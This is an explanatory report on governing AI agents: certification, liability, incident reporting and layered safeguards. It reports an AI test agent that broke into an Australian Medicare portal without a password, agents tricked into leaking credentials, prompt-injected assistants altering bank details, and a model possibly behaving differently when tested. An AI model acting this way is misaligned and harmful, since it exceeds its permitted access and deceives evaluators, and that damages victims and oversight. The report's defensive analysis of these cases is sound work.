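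The obvious solution is to reassess a system when it changes, even if its certificate hasn't expired. The AI Act requires this for high-risk systems when a provider makes a "substantial modification", roughly a change that the original assessment didn't anticipate and that affects whether the system meets the requirements. Providers can include some planned changes in the original assessment.

Somebody still has to decide which changes are substantial. The provider usually notices changes first, but it has a reason to call them minor. For agents, a sensible list of substantial changes would include a new model, a new tool, a wider permission and a rewrite of the standing instructions. The manufacturer could give its assistant access to another mailbox in a few minutes, and this might matter more than replacing the model.

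Re-testing doesn't require repeating the whole assessment. Software can rerun a set of attacks overnight after each update, and an outside assessor can come in when the results get worse or the system's permissions change. This works well for known attacks, but a person is needed to think of new ones.

### Passing a test may prove very little

Developers know roughly what assessors will test, and they can train for it. This is fine if the test represents the real danger. But a test can leave out an attack that works. Claude Code's auto mode had a clean result before Rehberger attacked it successfully.

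A little statistics makes the problem clearer. If a system passes *n* independent tests without a failure, its true failure rate on tests of that kind is probably below

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*),

with 95% confidence. For the 720 clean runs on Claude Code, that comes to about 0.4%. Yet Rehberger's attack worked more often than not. Both figures can be right, because the formula covers only attacks like those in the test. (It is also generous, since the testers repeated the same scenarios and the runs were therefore not independent.)

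Unlike a smart card, a model might also behave differently when it suspects it is being tested, as Astra may have done. Its certificate may then describe only how it behaves during certification.

Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports requiring written risk assessments but can't see how a law could specify one that a determined company would find hard to game. He says Anthropic has already written one safety framework for California's SB 53 and kept another as its real policy. This doesn't prove bad faith, since a legal filing and an internal policy can have different purposes, but an assessor should ask which one the staff follow.

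Assessors can reduce these problems by keeping some tests secret, hiring people to invent attacks and comparing test results with logs from ordinary use. Certificates should also list what the assessors tried, how long they spent and which configuration they used. A manufacturer would learn much more from reading "Forty attackers had two weeks with this version and these four tools" than from seeing a badge, although such a test still couldn't rule out later attacks.

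### Who chooses and pays the assessor?

A Common Criteria laboratory depends on fees from the vendors it examines, and each developer works with its own auditor under the White House accord. An auditor who is too strict may lose the next contract.

Pollution control in India provides unusually good evidence on this. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with industrial plants in Gujarat, where plants ordinarily chose and paid their own environmental auditors. For a randomly selected group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants they audited reduced their pollution.

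Plants were randomly assigned to the new system, so selection can't easily explain the result. Checking AI auditors would be harder, because a model's behaviour is much harder to measure than a smokestack's emissions. But AI auditors have the same incentive to please whoever pays them, and the experiment suggests that this incentive does real damage and that a better arrangement can fix much of it.

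AB 1405's independence rules partly achieve this. Random assignment and a common fund would do more, but the accord provides for neither.

Assessors can also depend on AI companies because the field is small. Hot Air argues that the outside assessors of AI are separate from Anthropic only on paper, because they share funders and personal connections with it. Its claims about personal lives are unverified and irrelevant. The shortage of independent experts is a more serious concern, since few people outside the frontier companies know how to evaluate a frontier model, and many of those who do have worked at one of these companies or hope to. Banking regulators face a similar problem and manage it with waiting periods between jobs, disclosure of interests and a public payroll. These measures still allow assessors to have industry experience.

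### What only a public authority can do

A company can narrow or end a voluntary arrangement when it becomes inconvenient. Mowshowitz praises Anthropic and OpenAI for admitting embedded evaluators, but says the evaluators have not received the full access of an employee, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property. That business reason is understandable, but it means the developer decides what its evaluators may see.

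A public authority can settle this by law. The Commission can already demand access to a general-purpose model and fine a developer that refuses. It can also order a model withdrawn, which no private auditor can do. Vellante objects that the accord sets up no such authority.

An opinion article in Common Dreams goes further and calls for federal licences. It argues that chemical companies carry insurance and post bonds to pay for accidents, but nobody could pay for a catastrophe on the scale that AI developers themselves describe, so a regulator must be able to stop in advance a system that could cause one. The article also points out that licensing did not destroy the aviation, pharmaceutical or nuclear industries.

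Certification risks giving an authority more power than its tests can justify. In *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, Mowshowitz quotes the policy writer Dean Ball, who wants a civilian agency to test models mostly in the open. Ball fears that classified testing could become a licensing system that nobody voted for. An authority that can block a release on secret grounds could also favour some companies over others, and outsiders would struggle to notice.

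The risk of catastrophe is a strong reason to give somebody the power to stop a dangerous model, but that reasoning applies much less to the manufacturer's ordinary risks. Insurance and compensation can usually cover the loss from a leaked contract or a payment to the wrong account, and an inspector would have to visit an enormous number of finance departments to prevent such losses. For risks of this size, a cheap yearly check of the assistant's permissions would probably do more good than a licence for the model.

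## Who is responsible when a deployed AI system causes harm?

The organisation that deploys an AI system usually has to answer to the people it harms, even when the developer could have prevented the harm more cheaply. Developers' standard contracts leave the deployer with most of the loss. The rules on reporting incidents are even weaker. When an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website in June 2026, the company decided for itself when to tell the government.

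### Preventing, paying and reporting

Calling someone "responsible" can mean that they could have prevented a harm, must pay for it, or must report it, and these may be different people. Suppose an email tricks the accounts-payable assistant into sending a supplier's contract to a criminal. The administrator who let the service account email anyone could have prevented the leak. The manufacturer may owe the supplier compensation for breaking a promise of confidentiality. The developer may be the only company that knows the same email has fooled forty other customers.

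Under containment, the deployer is mostly responsible for preventing harm, because a company that assumes its model is compromised has to treat any serious damage as a failure of the limits it placed on the model. Under alignment, the developer is responsible for prevention, because nobody else can retrain the model. Under certification, the assessor who approved the system shares responsibility, as does the state if it sets the requirements or can order a product off the market.

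Courts disagree about whether a certifier is liable when a product made under a system it approved causes harm. The German certification body TÜV Rheinland approved the quality system of PIP, a French company that secretly filled breast implants with industrial silicone. Germany's highest civil court rejected a patient's claim against TÜV Rheinland in 2017, but a Paris appeal court found the company negligent in 2021. A buyer of a certified AI system therefore shouldn't assume that it could recover damages from the certifier.

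### Moffatt v. Air Canada

According to Asianet Newsable, Nadella claims that companies cannot outsource responsibility to AI developers. The best-known ruling on the subject supports this claim, at least where customers are concerned.

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of buying a ticket. A page linked from that answer said the airline did not give the discount after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay. The airline argued, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.

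In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument. It held Air Canada responsible for everything on its website and found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It also found that Moffatt had no reason to check one part of the site against another. Air Canada had to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

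The Air Canada decision doesn't bind other courts, and it concerned a chatbot that only gave information. Air Canada didn't try to blame whoever supplied the software, so the tribunal didn't have to divide the loss between a deployer and a developer.

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from defending itself by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The company can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that someone else contributed to it. In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), a US federal judge let a job applicant's discrimination claim proceed against the supplier of screening software, while leaving employers open to such claims too. The judge reasoned that Workday could be the employers' legal agent because they had delegated part of their hiring to it. The ruling did not find that Workday had discriminated.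 Courts have so far issued few rulings on AI agents that send files or spend money by themselves.

A deployer generally can't answer an injured customer's claim by blaming the model. But it may be able to compensate the customer and then recover the money from the developer, just as a builder who pays a client for a collapsed wall can claim against whoever sold the faulty bricks. Whether the deployer can do this depends mainly on its contract with the developer.

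### What developers promise their customers

OpenAI and Anthropic promise little help of this kind in the standard terms they published for business customers in 2025. Both supply their services "as is" and do not guarantee accurate output. They exclude liability for indirect losses, such as lost profits, and cap most other claims at what the customer paid in the previous twelve months.

Both providers promise to defend business customers against certain claims that the service infringes copyright or other intellectual property, and not to train their models on business customers' data by default. But neither promises to compensate a customer whose agent follows instructions in a malicious email. Large customers may be able to negotiate better terms.

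Suppose the manufacturer pays $6,000 a year for its model and loses $90,000 because of a bad payment. It could recover at most $6,000, or about 7% of the loss, and it would first have to show that the developer had broken the contract.

This supports the objection that the principle that "deployers cannot outsource responsibility" moves the burden from those who build models to those who buy them. The developer collects fees from every customer, but each customer bears its own losses, so the developer has less reason to spend money on preventing those losses.

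Customers who bear the losses can put pressure on developers by choosing safer models when they can compare them, as they can with published prompt-injection results. This pressure doesn't address flaws that appear in no published test, and it can't come from small companies that have to accept whatever their software supplier has chosen.

Developers also have a fair argument for limiting their liability. They can't see what a customer connects to the model, and the same mistake might cost one customer $90 and another $90 million. With unlimited liability, a developer would in effect insure every customer against losses from the permissions they give the model, and careful customers would pay higher prices to cover careless ones. The claim about outsourcing is right about what a deployer owes to outsiders, but it doesn't settle who should ultimately bear the cost.

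### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply?

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed that responsibility for a harm should fall on the *least-cost avoider*, whoever can prevent it most cheaply. He reasoned that people who must pay for a harm have an incentive to prevent it.

Suppose a harm would cost *L*. If party *i* spends *Bᵢ* on prevention, the probability of the harm falls to *pᵢ*. The total expected cost is then

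*Cᵢ* = *Bᵢ* + *pᵢL*.

The least-cost avoider is the party with the lowest *Cᵢ*. *Cᵢ* includes *pᵢL* because a cheap precaution that rarely works may cost more overall than an expensive one that works.

A developer's work can protect many customers. Suppose the developer could fix a problem once for *B*, while *N* deployers would each have to spend *b* to address it themselves. If both fixes work equally well, the developer is the cheaper avoider whenever *B* < *Nb*. The following cases use invented monetary figures to show how the answer changes.

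Suppose a leaked contract would cost the manufacturer $200,000. At the 18% yearly chance of a leak calculated earlier, the expected loss is about $36,000 a year. An administrator could prevent nearly all of that loss by restricting outgoing email, for perhaps $1,000. The developer would have to eliminate prompt injection to do the same, and nobody knows how to do that. Even if the developer halved each malicious email's chance of success, the manufacturer's expected loss would still be about $19,000.

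The deployer should therefore bear this loss. If the manufacturer had bought a finished assistant with no setting for restricting email, the firm that built the assistant would be the least-cost avoider instead. The developer still has good reason to improve the model, because some customers can't restrict outgoing email without making their agents useless.

**A model that ignores its instructions.** Suppose the manufacturer's standing instructions forbid paying for a machine before it passes its acceptance test, and the assistant pays anyway. The required field for the test date would enforce this rule for perhaps $3,000, much less than a $90,000 loss. But the manufacturer has many other instructions, and so do other customers. If 5,000 customers each spent $3,000 on such checks, they would spend $15 million in total. A developer that could make its model equally reliable with $5 million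 of extra training would be the cheaper avoider.

Training usually reduces disobedience without eliminating it, so it makes sense for the deployer and developer to share responsibility. The deployer should answer for large, foreseeable losses that a simple check would have stopped. The developer should answer when the model follows clear instructions less reliably than the developer claimed. Responsibility also depends on whether the developer disclosed the model's failure rate. OpenAI has published Astra's rate of unauthorised transactions, so a customer who gives the model unchecked control of payments can't claim to be surprised when it makes an unauthorised one. A developer that found such a rate and kept it secret would have a much weaker defence.

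If a developer's internal tests show that a model treats out-of-office replies as approval, and the developer releases it without telling anyone, the developer should pay for the resulting losses. It could have warned every customer with one paragraph, whereas a manufacturer using the model would have had to hire specialists to rediscover the problem.

Responsibility is harder to assign when neither the developer nor the deployer knew about the flaw, for instance because someone had planted a backdoor in the training data. The developer is still in the best position to look for a backdoor, and making it pay for the harm would encourage it to look harder. But a deployer can limit the damage from a flaw it doesn't know about, so there is a case for making it bear the losses that ordinary limits on the system's permissions would have prevented.

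The principle has weaknesses. Courts rarely have good estimates of these costs, and almost any precaution looks cheap after an accident. The least-cost avoider may also be bankrupt or unknown to the victim. It is therefore often fairer to let the victim claim from the deployer and let the deployer recover what it can from the developer. But the deployer can only do so if its contract allows it, and standard terms mostly don't.

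### Duties under the EU AI Act

The AI Act divides the duties for high-risk systems between providers and deployers, in a way that roughly follows who can do what. The provider has to design the system safely and complete the conformity assessment before selling it. Article 26 gives the deployer these duties:

- use the system according to the provider's instructions;
- assign human oversight to people with the necessary training and authority;
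- make sure the input data is relevant and representative, where the deployer controls it;
- monitor the system, and suspend its use and tell the provider and the authorities if it appears to pose a serious risk;
- keep its automatic logs for at least six months, where the deployer controls them.

Under Article 25, a deployer becomes the provider, with all of a provider's duties, if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or starts using an ordinary system for a high-risk purpose. The accounts-payable assistant isn't high-risk, but the manufacturer would become a provider if it used the assistant to rank job applicants. The original provider would then have to cooperate and share technical information, unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk uses.

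This division is sensible because a company that uses a general tool for hiring knows it is doing so, and the developer may not. But these duties are among those postponed until at least December 2027. Regulators enforce them mainly through fines, which go to the state, so someone who has lost money needs a different law to recover it.

### The revised Product Liability Directive

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, whether the customer installs it or uses it online. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

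The directive also lets a court order a company to disclose relevant evidence it holds. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. A court can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity would make either excessively difficult to prove, provided the claimant shows that it is likely. A manufacturer can remain liable for defects caused by its later updates, and it cannot use a contract to exclude its liability to the injured person.

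This comes close to the least-cost principle when a consumer is harmed by a flaw only the developer could see. A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although countries may restrict this defence. Developers will probably rely on it often, because so much about how models behave is still unknown.

The directive offers the manufacturer almost no help if its accounts-payable assistant causes harm. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property that they don't use exclusively for work, or the destruction or corruption of data that they don't use professionally. Someone could claim if an AI agent deleted their family photos. The directive doesn't cover a company that pays the wrong invoice, because the loss is purely financial, or one whose contract is leaked, because the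 data isn't destroyed or corrupted. The manufacturer would have to rely on its contract with the developer or on national negligence law. The European Commission proposed a separate directive that would have made some negligence claims about AI easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

### The Medicare portal incident

The incident in Australia involved an OpenAI agent under test. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages released to parliament. The agent's task was to research medical spending, and it lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, it failed to get non-public data from a government health institute and turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It found a way to run instructions on the portal's server without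 a password and retrieved non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

| Date | Event | Days since access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident | up to 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff see the email | 84 |
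| 19 September | The prime minister's office has been informed | 92 |

OpenAI had sent the email to an inbox for security tips from the public. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said he was deeply disappointed by the delay, but wanted to know why government systems had missed the intrusion. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary hearing in October that the company had wanted to understand the facts before contacting anyone. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he now thinks it is better to tell people early with partial information. He also agreed that the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email.

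A strict reporting deadline would have removed only part of the 83-day delay. If the law had required OpenAI to report within three days of discovery, the government might have heard in mid-August instead of September, almost four weeks earlier. The deadline would not have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI recorded the incident, so detection matters at least as much. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* gives some evidence that detection can improve. After OpenAI began monitoring its training models in real time, it reported another hack to the state of New South Wales within 48 hours.

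OpenAI was testing its own model, so no separate deployer was involved. Services Australia was the victim, although it might have prevented the breach by fixing its portal. Kwon suggested that Australian organisations should invest more in protecting their websites, which is good advice but a poor basis for assigning blame. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations of incidents involving its agents. One set of limits on the agents' internet access could have protected all of them, while each organisation would have had to search for its own unknown flaws. Under the least-cost principle, OpenAI should therefore be responsible.

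### Who must disclose an incident?

According to CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*, OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Australian parliament that notifying victims was at their discretion and that they would welcome a legal duty. Laws elsewhere might not have covered the breach. California's SB 53 gives large developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", but its definition focuses on deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks. The AI Act's reporting duty for developers covers only serious incidents, and a breach of a statistics portal may not count as one.

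Albanese announced in November that Australia would make AI incident reporting mandatory, as part of AI legislation planned for 2027. The government's review was more cautious, recommending only that the government "consider" mandatory, time-bound reporting, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the review also suggested a "failure to prevent" offence for companies whose models cause harm they took no reasonable steps to prevent. Albanese did not answer directly when asked whether OpenAI had avoided charges because it hadn't technically broken the law.

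In the United States, President Trump's Super Intelligence Force, created on 4 October to coordinate AI policy, has made stronger demands without clear legal backing. On 9 October it warned that companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair any harm. It said it would not tolerate delay, according to NDTV's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella Calls For 'Emergency Brake' On Advanced AI*, but did not specify the consequences. UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*, relaying an Axios report, says the Force called disclosure a national security duty but did not say how compliance would be checked.

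The warning followed Anthropic's disclosure that a test model had submitted 20 visa applications through a public form on the State Department's website. The department processed none of them, and its systems were not compromised. Eight days later the head of the Force, Jay Clayton, said the Force was still considering mandatory reporting. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) also quotes him on developers whose products hack websites: "If your product does that, you are responsible." The Force's recommendations are due in early February 2027. Until a statute or regulation supports it, the October warning is best understood as political pressure, though a company that depends on the government's goodwill may well comply.

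These proposals all concentrate on developers, but a deployer can be the first to notice a problem, as when the manufacturer's clerk discovers that a hidden paragraph has changed a bank account number. Telling the supplier would help one company. If the manufacturer also told the developer, the developer could look for the same attack on other customers. The AI Act doesn't generally require the manufacturer to report this to the developer outside the rules for high-risk systems.

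### When the log names only the user

Assigning responsibility requires evidence about who did what, and an agent can make that evidence ambiguous. Many agents work through an employee's account, so if a supplier's bank details change, the log may show only that the employee changed them. The employee may have typed the change or told the agent to make it. The agent may also have misunderstood a request or obeyed an attacker's email. The log entry would be the same in all four cases, although different people could be responsible.

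The accounts-payable assistant has its own service account, so its log at least separates it from the finance staff. The entry still doesn't show which email prompted the change. A more useful log would connect several records:

| What the log records | What it helps investigators decide |
|---|---|
| The agent's identity and that of the person it works for | Whether a person or the agent made the change |
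| The request and any outside text the agent had read | Whether an attacker influenced it |
| The model version and standing instructions | Whether an update by the developer or an edit by the deployer preceded the failure |
| The tool call and the rule that allowed it | Whether the permissions were too broad |
| The approval and what the approver could see | Whether the reviewer was careless or lacked the necessary information |

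An internet standard from 2020, OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange, already lets a login token name both the user and the program acting for that user. But each application still has to record both names, and the agent's operator has to be willing to identify the agent. In a 2025 lawsuit, Amazon accused the AI company Perplexity of disguising a shopping agent as an ordinary Chrome browser. Perplexity argues that an agent working for a user should have that user's permissions. Even if Perplexity is right, a shop that can't recognise the agent will find it hard to tell a customer's mistake from the agent's.

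The company under suspicion may also hold most of the evidence. In the Medicare case, the agent used no account, so Services Australia had no username to trace, and OpenAI's own records revealed the breach. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, OpenAI is reviewing its agents' tests as far back as November 2025. That period was about eleven months long by the October hearing, so a company that kept logs only for the AI Act's six-month minimum would already have lost almost half of them. Keeping logs longer is also risky, because a log that contains every email and contract an agent has read is a target for theft.

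## Should an organisation choose one approach or combine them?

Most organisations should combine the approaches, because a resistant model and a good security policy can each stop attacks that get past the other. Removing permissions the agent doesn't need is usually the best first step, because it works however the model behaves. Combining safeguards helps less the more often they fail together.

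### A thousand malicious emails

Suppose criminals send the accounts-payable assistant 1,000 emails, each telling it to replace a supplier's bank details. All the figures in this example are illustrative. The model has a 1% chance of obeying each email. The manufacturer's security policy is supposed to block the change, but there is a 5% chance that it has a gap that lets the change through. The expected number of harmful changes is

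1,000 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.5.

If the manufacturer relied on the model alone, it could expect 10 harmful changes. If it relied on the policy alone, with a model that obeyed every email, it could expect 50. With both, it could expect far fewer than with either alone.

The average of 0.5 hides what is likely to happen. The same policy handles all 1,000 emails, and the gap is either there or not. There is a 95% chance of no gap and no harm, and a 5% chance of a gap and about ten harmful changes. Improving the model and improving the policy affect these outcomes differently:

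| Improvement | Average harmful changes | Harmful changes if there is a gap | Chance of any harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | About 10 | 5% |
| Halve the model's chance of obeying | 0.25 | About 5 | 5% |
| Halve the chance of a gap | 0.25 | About 10 | 2.5% |
| Halve both | 0.125 | About 5 | 2.5% |
| Remove permission to edit bank details | 0 | 0 | 0% |

A better policy reduces the chance of a gap in the organisation's controls, while a model that obeys malicious emails half as often limits the harm if a gap occurs. If each harmful change costs the manufacturer one payment, the better model might reduce its losses from ten payments to five. With a confidential contract, the first leak may do most of the damage, so reducing the chance of a gap is worth more. The model would have to improve enormously to prevent that first leak as effectively, because a gap would probably still lead to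 at least one successful attack even if the model obeyed only one malicious email in 1,000.

Removing the permission eliminates this harm, as long as the assistant has no other way to change the record. A clerk would then have to enter genuine changes by hand. The manufacturer can't do the same for inflated invoices, because the assistant must be able to prepare payments.

A gap in the policy is also easier to find than a weakness in the model. A tester can send the forbidden request straight to the reference monitor, which will reveal any gap for that request on the first try. If the tester instead sent 100 malicious emails through the assistant, there would be a 37% chance that the model refused them all and the gap went unnoticed.

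### Failures with a shared cause

Multiplying 1% by 5% assumes that the model is no more likely to obey when the policy has a gap. But suppose an administrator believes that any email from a supplier's registered address is genuine. He adds an exception to the policy for those emails and instructs the assistant to trust them. A criminal who takes over a supplier's mailbox can then get past both safeguards because of the same mistake.

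Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the formula for two safeguards that fail with probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂. The chance that both fail on the same input is

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)),

where *ρ* is the correlation between their failures. When *ρ* is zero, only the simple product remains. With 1% and 5%, a correlation of just 0.2 raises the expected number of harmful changes from 0.5 to about 4.8. At the highest correlation possible with these figures, about 0.44, the model obeys only when the policy has a gap. The expected number is then 10, so the policy might as well not exist.

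Adding safeguards reduces risk less when they tend to fail together. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) imagine ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If they are perfectly correlated, all ten fail together 10% of the time. After analysing seven alignment techniques, Dung and Mai tentatively conclude that the cheapest and most common ones share almost all their weaknesses. Their exercise is theoretical and concerns catastrophic risks, but it is a reason not to count two kinds of training as two independent layers.

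*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested a set of fixed rules and four language models acting as judges, separately and in combination, on 560 agent actions that should have been blocked. The rules missed 13.4% of the actions and one judge missed 10.5%. Together they missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent. Two judges that each missed 10.5% together missed 5.2%, compared with the 1.1% expected if their misses were independent. Using judges from different companies didn't reliably help.

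This supports pairing a model with fixed rules rather than with another model. However, no attacker was adapting to the checks, and Yang found no correlation between the rules and the judges but couldn't prove that they were independent. Even if they are independent, the rules can still perform badly. They missed 52.9% of the harmful actions in a set about cloud systems, which they weren't written for. Yang also tested checks on an agent's actions, not the agent's own resistance to manipulation, so the results apply only indirectly to the manufacturer's calculation.

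Yang also added a pack of extra rules. By one measure, it reduced the rules' own miss rate by 20%, but it caught nothing that three judges together had missed. A company buying a security product should therefore ask what it catches that the existing safeguards don't, and the best way to find out is to test the assembled system. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiments on jailbreaks, combined safeguards let through more attacks than separate tests had predicted, wherever the results were precise enough to tell.

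### Where certification enters

Certification doesn't appear in the multiplication, but it affects how confident the manufacturer can be in the 1% and the 5%.

Suppose an assessor finds an existing gap 80% of the time and never reports one that isn't there. The 5% chance of a gap then divides into a 4% chance that the assessor finds it and a 1% chance that the assessor misses it. If the assessor finds nothing, the manufacturer can lower its estimate of the chance of a gap from 5% to about 1%.

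If nobody acts on the assessor's findings, the expected number of harmful changes, averaged over the possible findings, is still 0.5. If the manufacturer closes any gap the assessor finds, that number falls to 0.1. Similarly, learning that the model obeys 3% of malicious emails instead of 1% helps only if the manufacturer changes the model, tightens the permissions or decides not to use the assistant.

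### The case for starting with data controls

Madhu Shashanka, chief scientist at the data-security company Concentric AI, thinks the security of an agent depends more on an organisation's data than on the model. Help Net Security's *LLM agent security needs more than guardrails* summarises his three layers:

- **Input controls** determine which documents, systems and credentials the agent can reach.
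- **Behavioural controls**, such as guardrails and injection detection, try to influence or check how the model behaves.
- **Output and action controls** limit what leaves the system and what the agent can do.

Shashanka argues that behavioural controls make bad outcomes less frequent but never eliminate them, whereas an agent cannot leak a file it cannot read. The manufacturer could therefore give the assistant a list of agreed prices instead of the signed contracts.

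Tests by the identity company Okta support this advice. Two agents leaked credentials, which they could not have done if they had never received them. SC Media's *Phishing the agent* reports that one agent, asked by researchers to complete a form for a fictitious business, entered all its stored passwords and keys into a visible field, although nobody had asked for them. The other refused to reveal a secret token in a chat, but the researchers got it to post a screenshot that showed the token.

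Shashanka's employer benefits from this advice, but the reasoning doesn't depend on trusting him. The reasoning is weaker for harm that involves no secret data, such as paying an inflated invoice. If a company's model is very easy to manipulate, switching to a better one could also be the quickest large improvement. The average harm depends on the product of the two probabilities, so halving either reduces it equally, and the manufacturer should start with whichever is cheaper to halve.

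### What tight limits cost in practice

Security chiefs worry that restricting agents will make them useless. *CISOs Race to Control AI Agents Without Destroying Their Value* (Townsend, 2026) describes them as struggling to stop agents with too many privileges from causing unintended harm. SC Media calls the problem a "catch-22" because nobody can guarantee that guardrails in the model will work, but an agent with very restricted access can't do its job.

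Michael Scott, chief information security officer at the data company Immuta, would accept some of that cost. In Help Net Security's *Immuta CISO predicts critical AI incidents at major enterprises within 18 months* (2026), he says, much as Garman does, that an agent shouldn't automatically receive all its user's privileges, because it may use them in ways nobody anticipated. Immuta lets employees build agents but reviews each one before they can publish it or connect it to something new.

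Many organisations put off restricting what their AI agents may do. Help Net Security's *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (2026) reports a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers, most of whom agreed that limiting access matters more than trying to predict every threat. Yet only a quarter named an explicit definition of what the agent may do as one of their two main controls. That put it last, while guardrails were near the top. Raghu Nandakumara of the security company Illumio says that nobody wants to disrupt a useful agent, so organisations plan to restrict it once they understand it better, but rarely do.

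Alger (2026) reports similar neglect in *Only 33% of AI Agents Provisioned With Least-Privilege Access*. These surveys show that people avoid tight limits, but they don't measure how much value would be lost by imposing them. The best figures for that loss still come from benchmarks such as AgentDojo, where it ranged from almost nothing to most of the agent's work.

### Priorities for different organisations

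**An organisation with limited staff** should avoid controls that need constant maintenance. It can choose a model with good published results, remove unnecessary permissions and use the security tools it already has. Gartner analyst Meghan Hollis says in IT Brew's *7 tried-and-true controls for agentic AI* that a company can build an isolated test environment from ordinary firewall rules and network segmentation, without buying a dedicated product. A commentary in SC Media argues that most organisations can extend their existing reviews of suppliers and new technology to cover AI.

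Temporary access is especially dangerous when nobody has time to check it. ITPro's *AI agents are gaining employee-level access* recommends giving every agent a named owner and an expiry date, because access granted for a pilot often continues after the agent enters everyday use. An expiry date especially helps a small team, since the access ends even if everyone forgets about it.

**An organisation handling regulated data**, such as a bank or a hospital, should put more of its effort into data controls and evidence that they work. It often can't undo a leak and may have to explain to a regulator who could see which records. The consultancy Cognizant (2026) calls alignment and containment complementary, but says only containment gives a company controls that it owns and can provide evidence for. Certification is more valuable to an organisation like this than to most companies, provided it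 covers the deployed system.

Nandakumara says British and Australian financial regulators expect a named person to be accountable for what AI does. He thinks this should be the business leader who approved the AI's use, with the security chief responsible for the limits on it. The accountable person would need good records, but only 49% of respondents in the survey said they could see and audit every action an agent takes.

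**An organisation whose agents need wide access** has to rely more on alignment, because an administrator can't list in advance every acceptable action for an agent that writes code, for example. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes isolation as safe but hard to maintain, because each new capability needs configuring.

The organisation can still decide where the wide access applies. It could let the agent do almost anything to a copy of the organisation's code but give it no credentials for the live system or customer records. A person or an automatic process outside the agent's control would then move finished work to the live system. If the agent needs to change the live system directly, the choice of model matters a great deal, and some tasks may be too risky to delegate.

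### Does trust in one safeguard lead people to neglect another?

Adding safeguards could plausibly make an organisation less secure, but there is little direct evidence of this from AI. Scott Sagan's *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) examines why more guards might make nuclear facilities less secure. *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) lists his three reasons: safeguards can fail from a shared cause, guards can leave the work to others ("social shirking"), and people can take more risks because they feel protected ("overcompensation"). The paper's computer simulation supported two of the three.

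Bunn, in *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, cites some evidence, partly from interviews with guards, that such effects occurred at American nuclear plants after 2001. He adds that this doesn't rule out a substantial benefit from extra guards. Likewise, a second AI safeguard can make people somewhat careless and still be worth having.

Organisations are relaxing human review. ITPro reports that a quarter of organisations require it before high-risk AI actions, down from 40% six months earlier. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes an Anthropic study in which new users of Claude Code let it run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, and more experienced users did so more often. Growing trust in the model could explain both trends, but so could impatience or better automatic checks.

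*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test of how well people review an agent's requests. Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to do a coding exercise and replaced one routine approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Auto mode, the automatic check that Anthropic was promoting, blocked 89% of the same commands.

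The decline suggests fatigue rather than trust in another safeguard. People might be more careful with their own company's systems. Tired reviewers also added little to auto mode, which missed 116 of the commands. People caught only 6 of those, about 5%. They did worse on the commands that auto mode missed than on the rest, so the two checks may share some weaknesses.

Even slight overcompensation could cancel out the benefit of a better model. Suppose the manufacturer switches to a model that obeys 0.5% of malicious emails instead of 1%. The administrator feels safer and approves more exceptions, which raises the chance of a gap from 5% to 15%. The expected number of harmful changes then rises from 0.5 to 0.75. The manufacturer can guard against this by testing its policy with a script that requests every forbidden action, as a fully compromised model might. The policy would have to block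 these requests without the model's help, so a better model could not make up for a careless exception.
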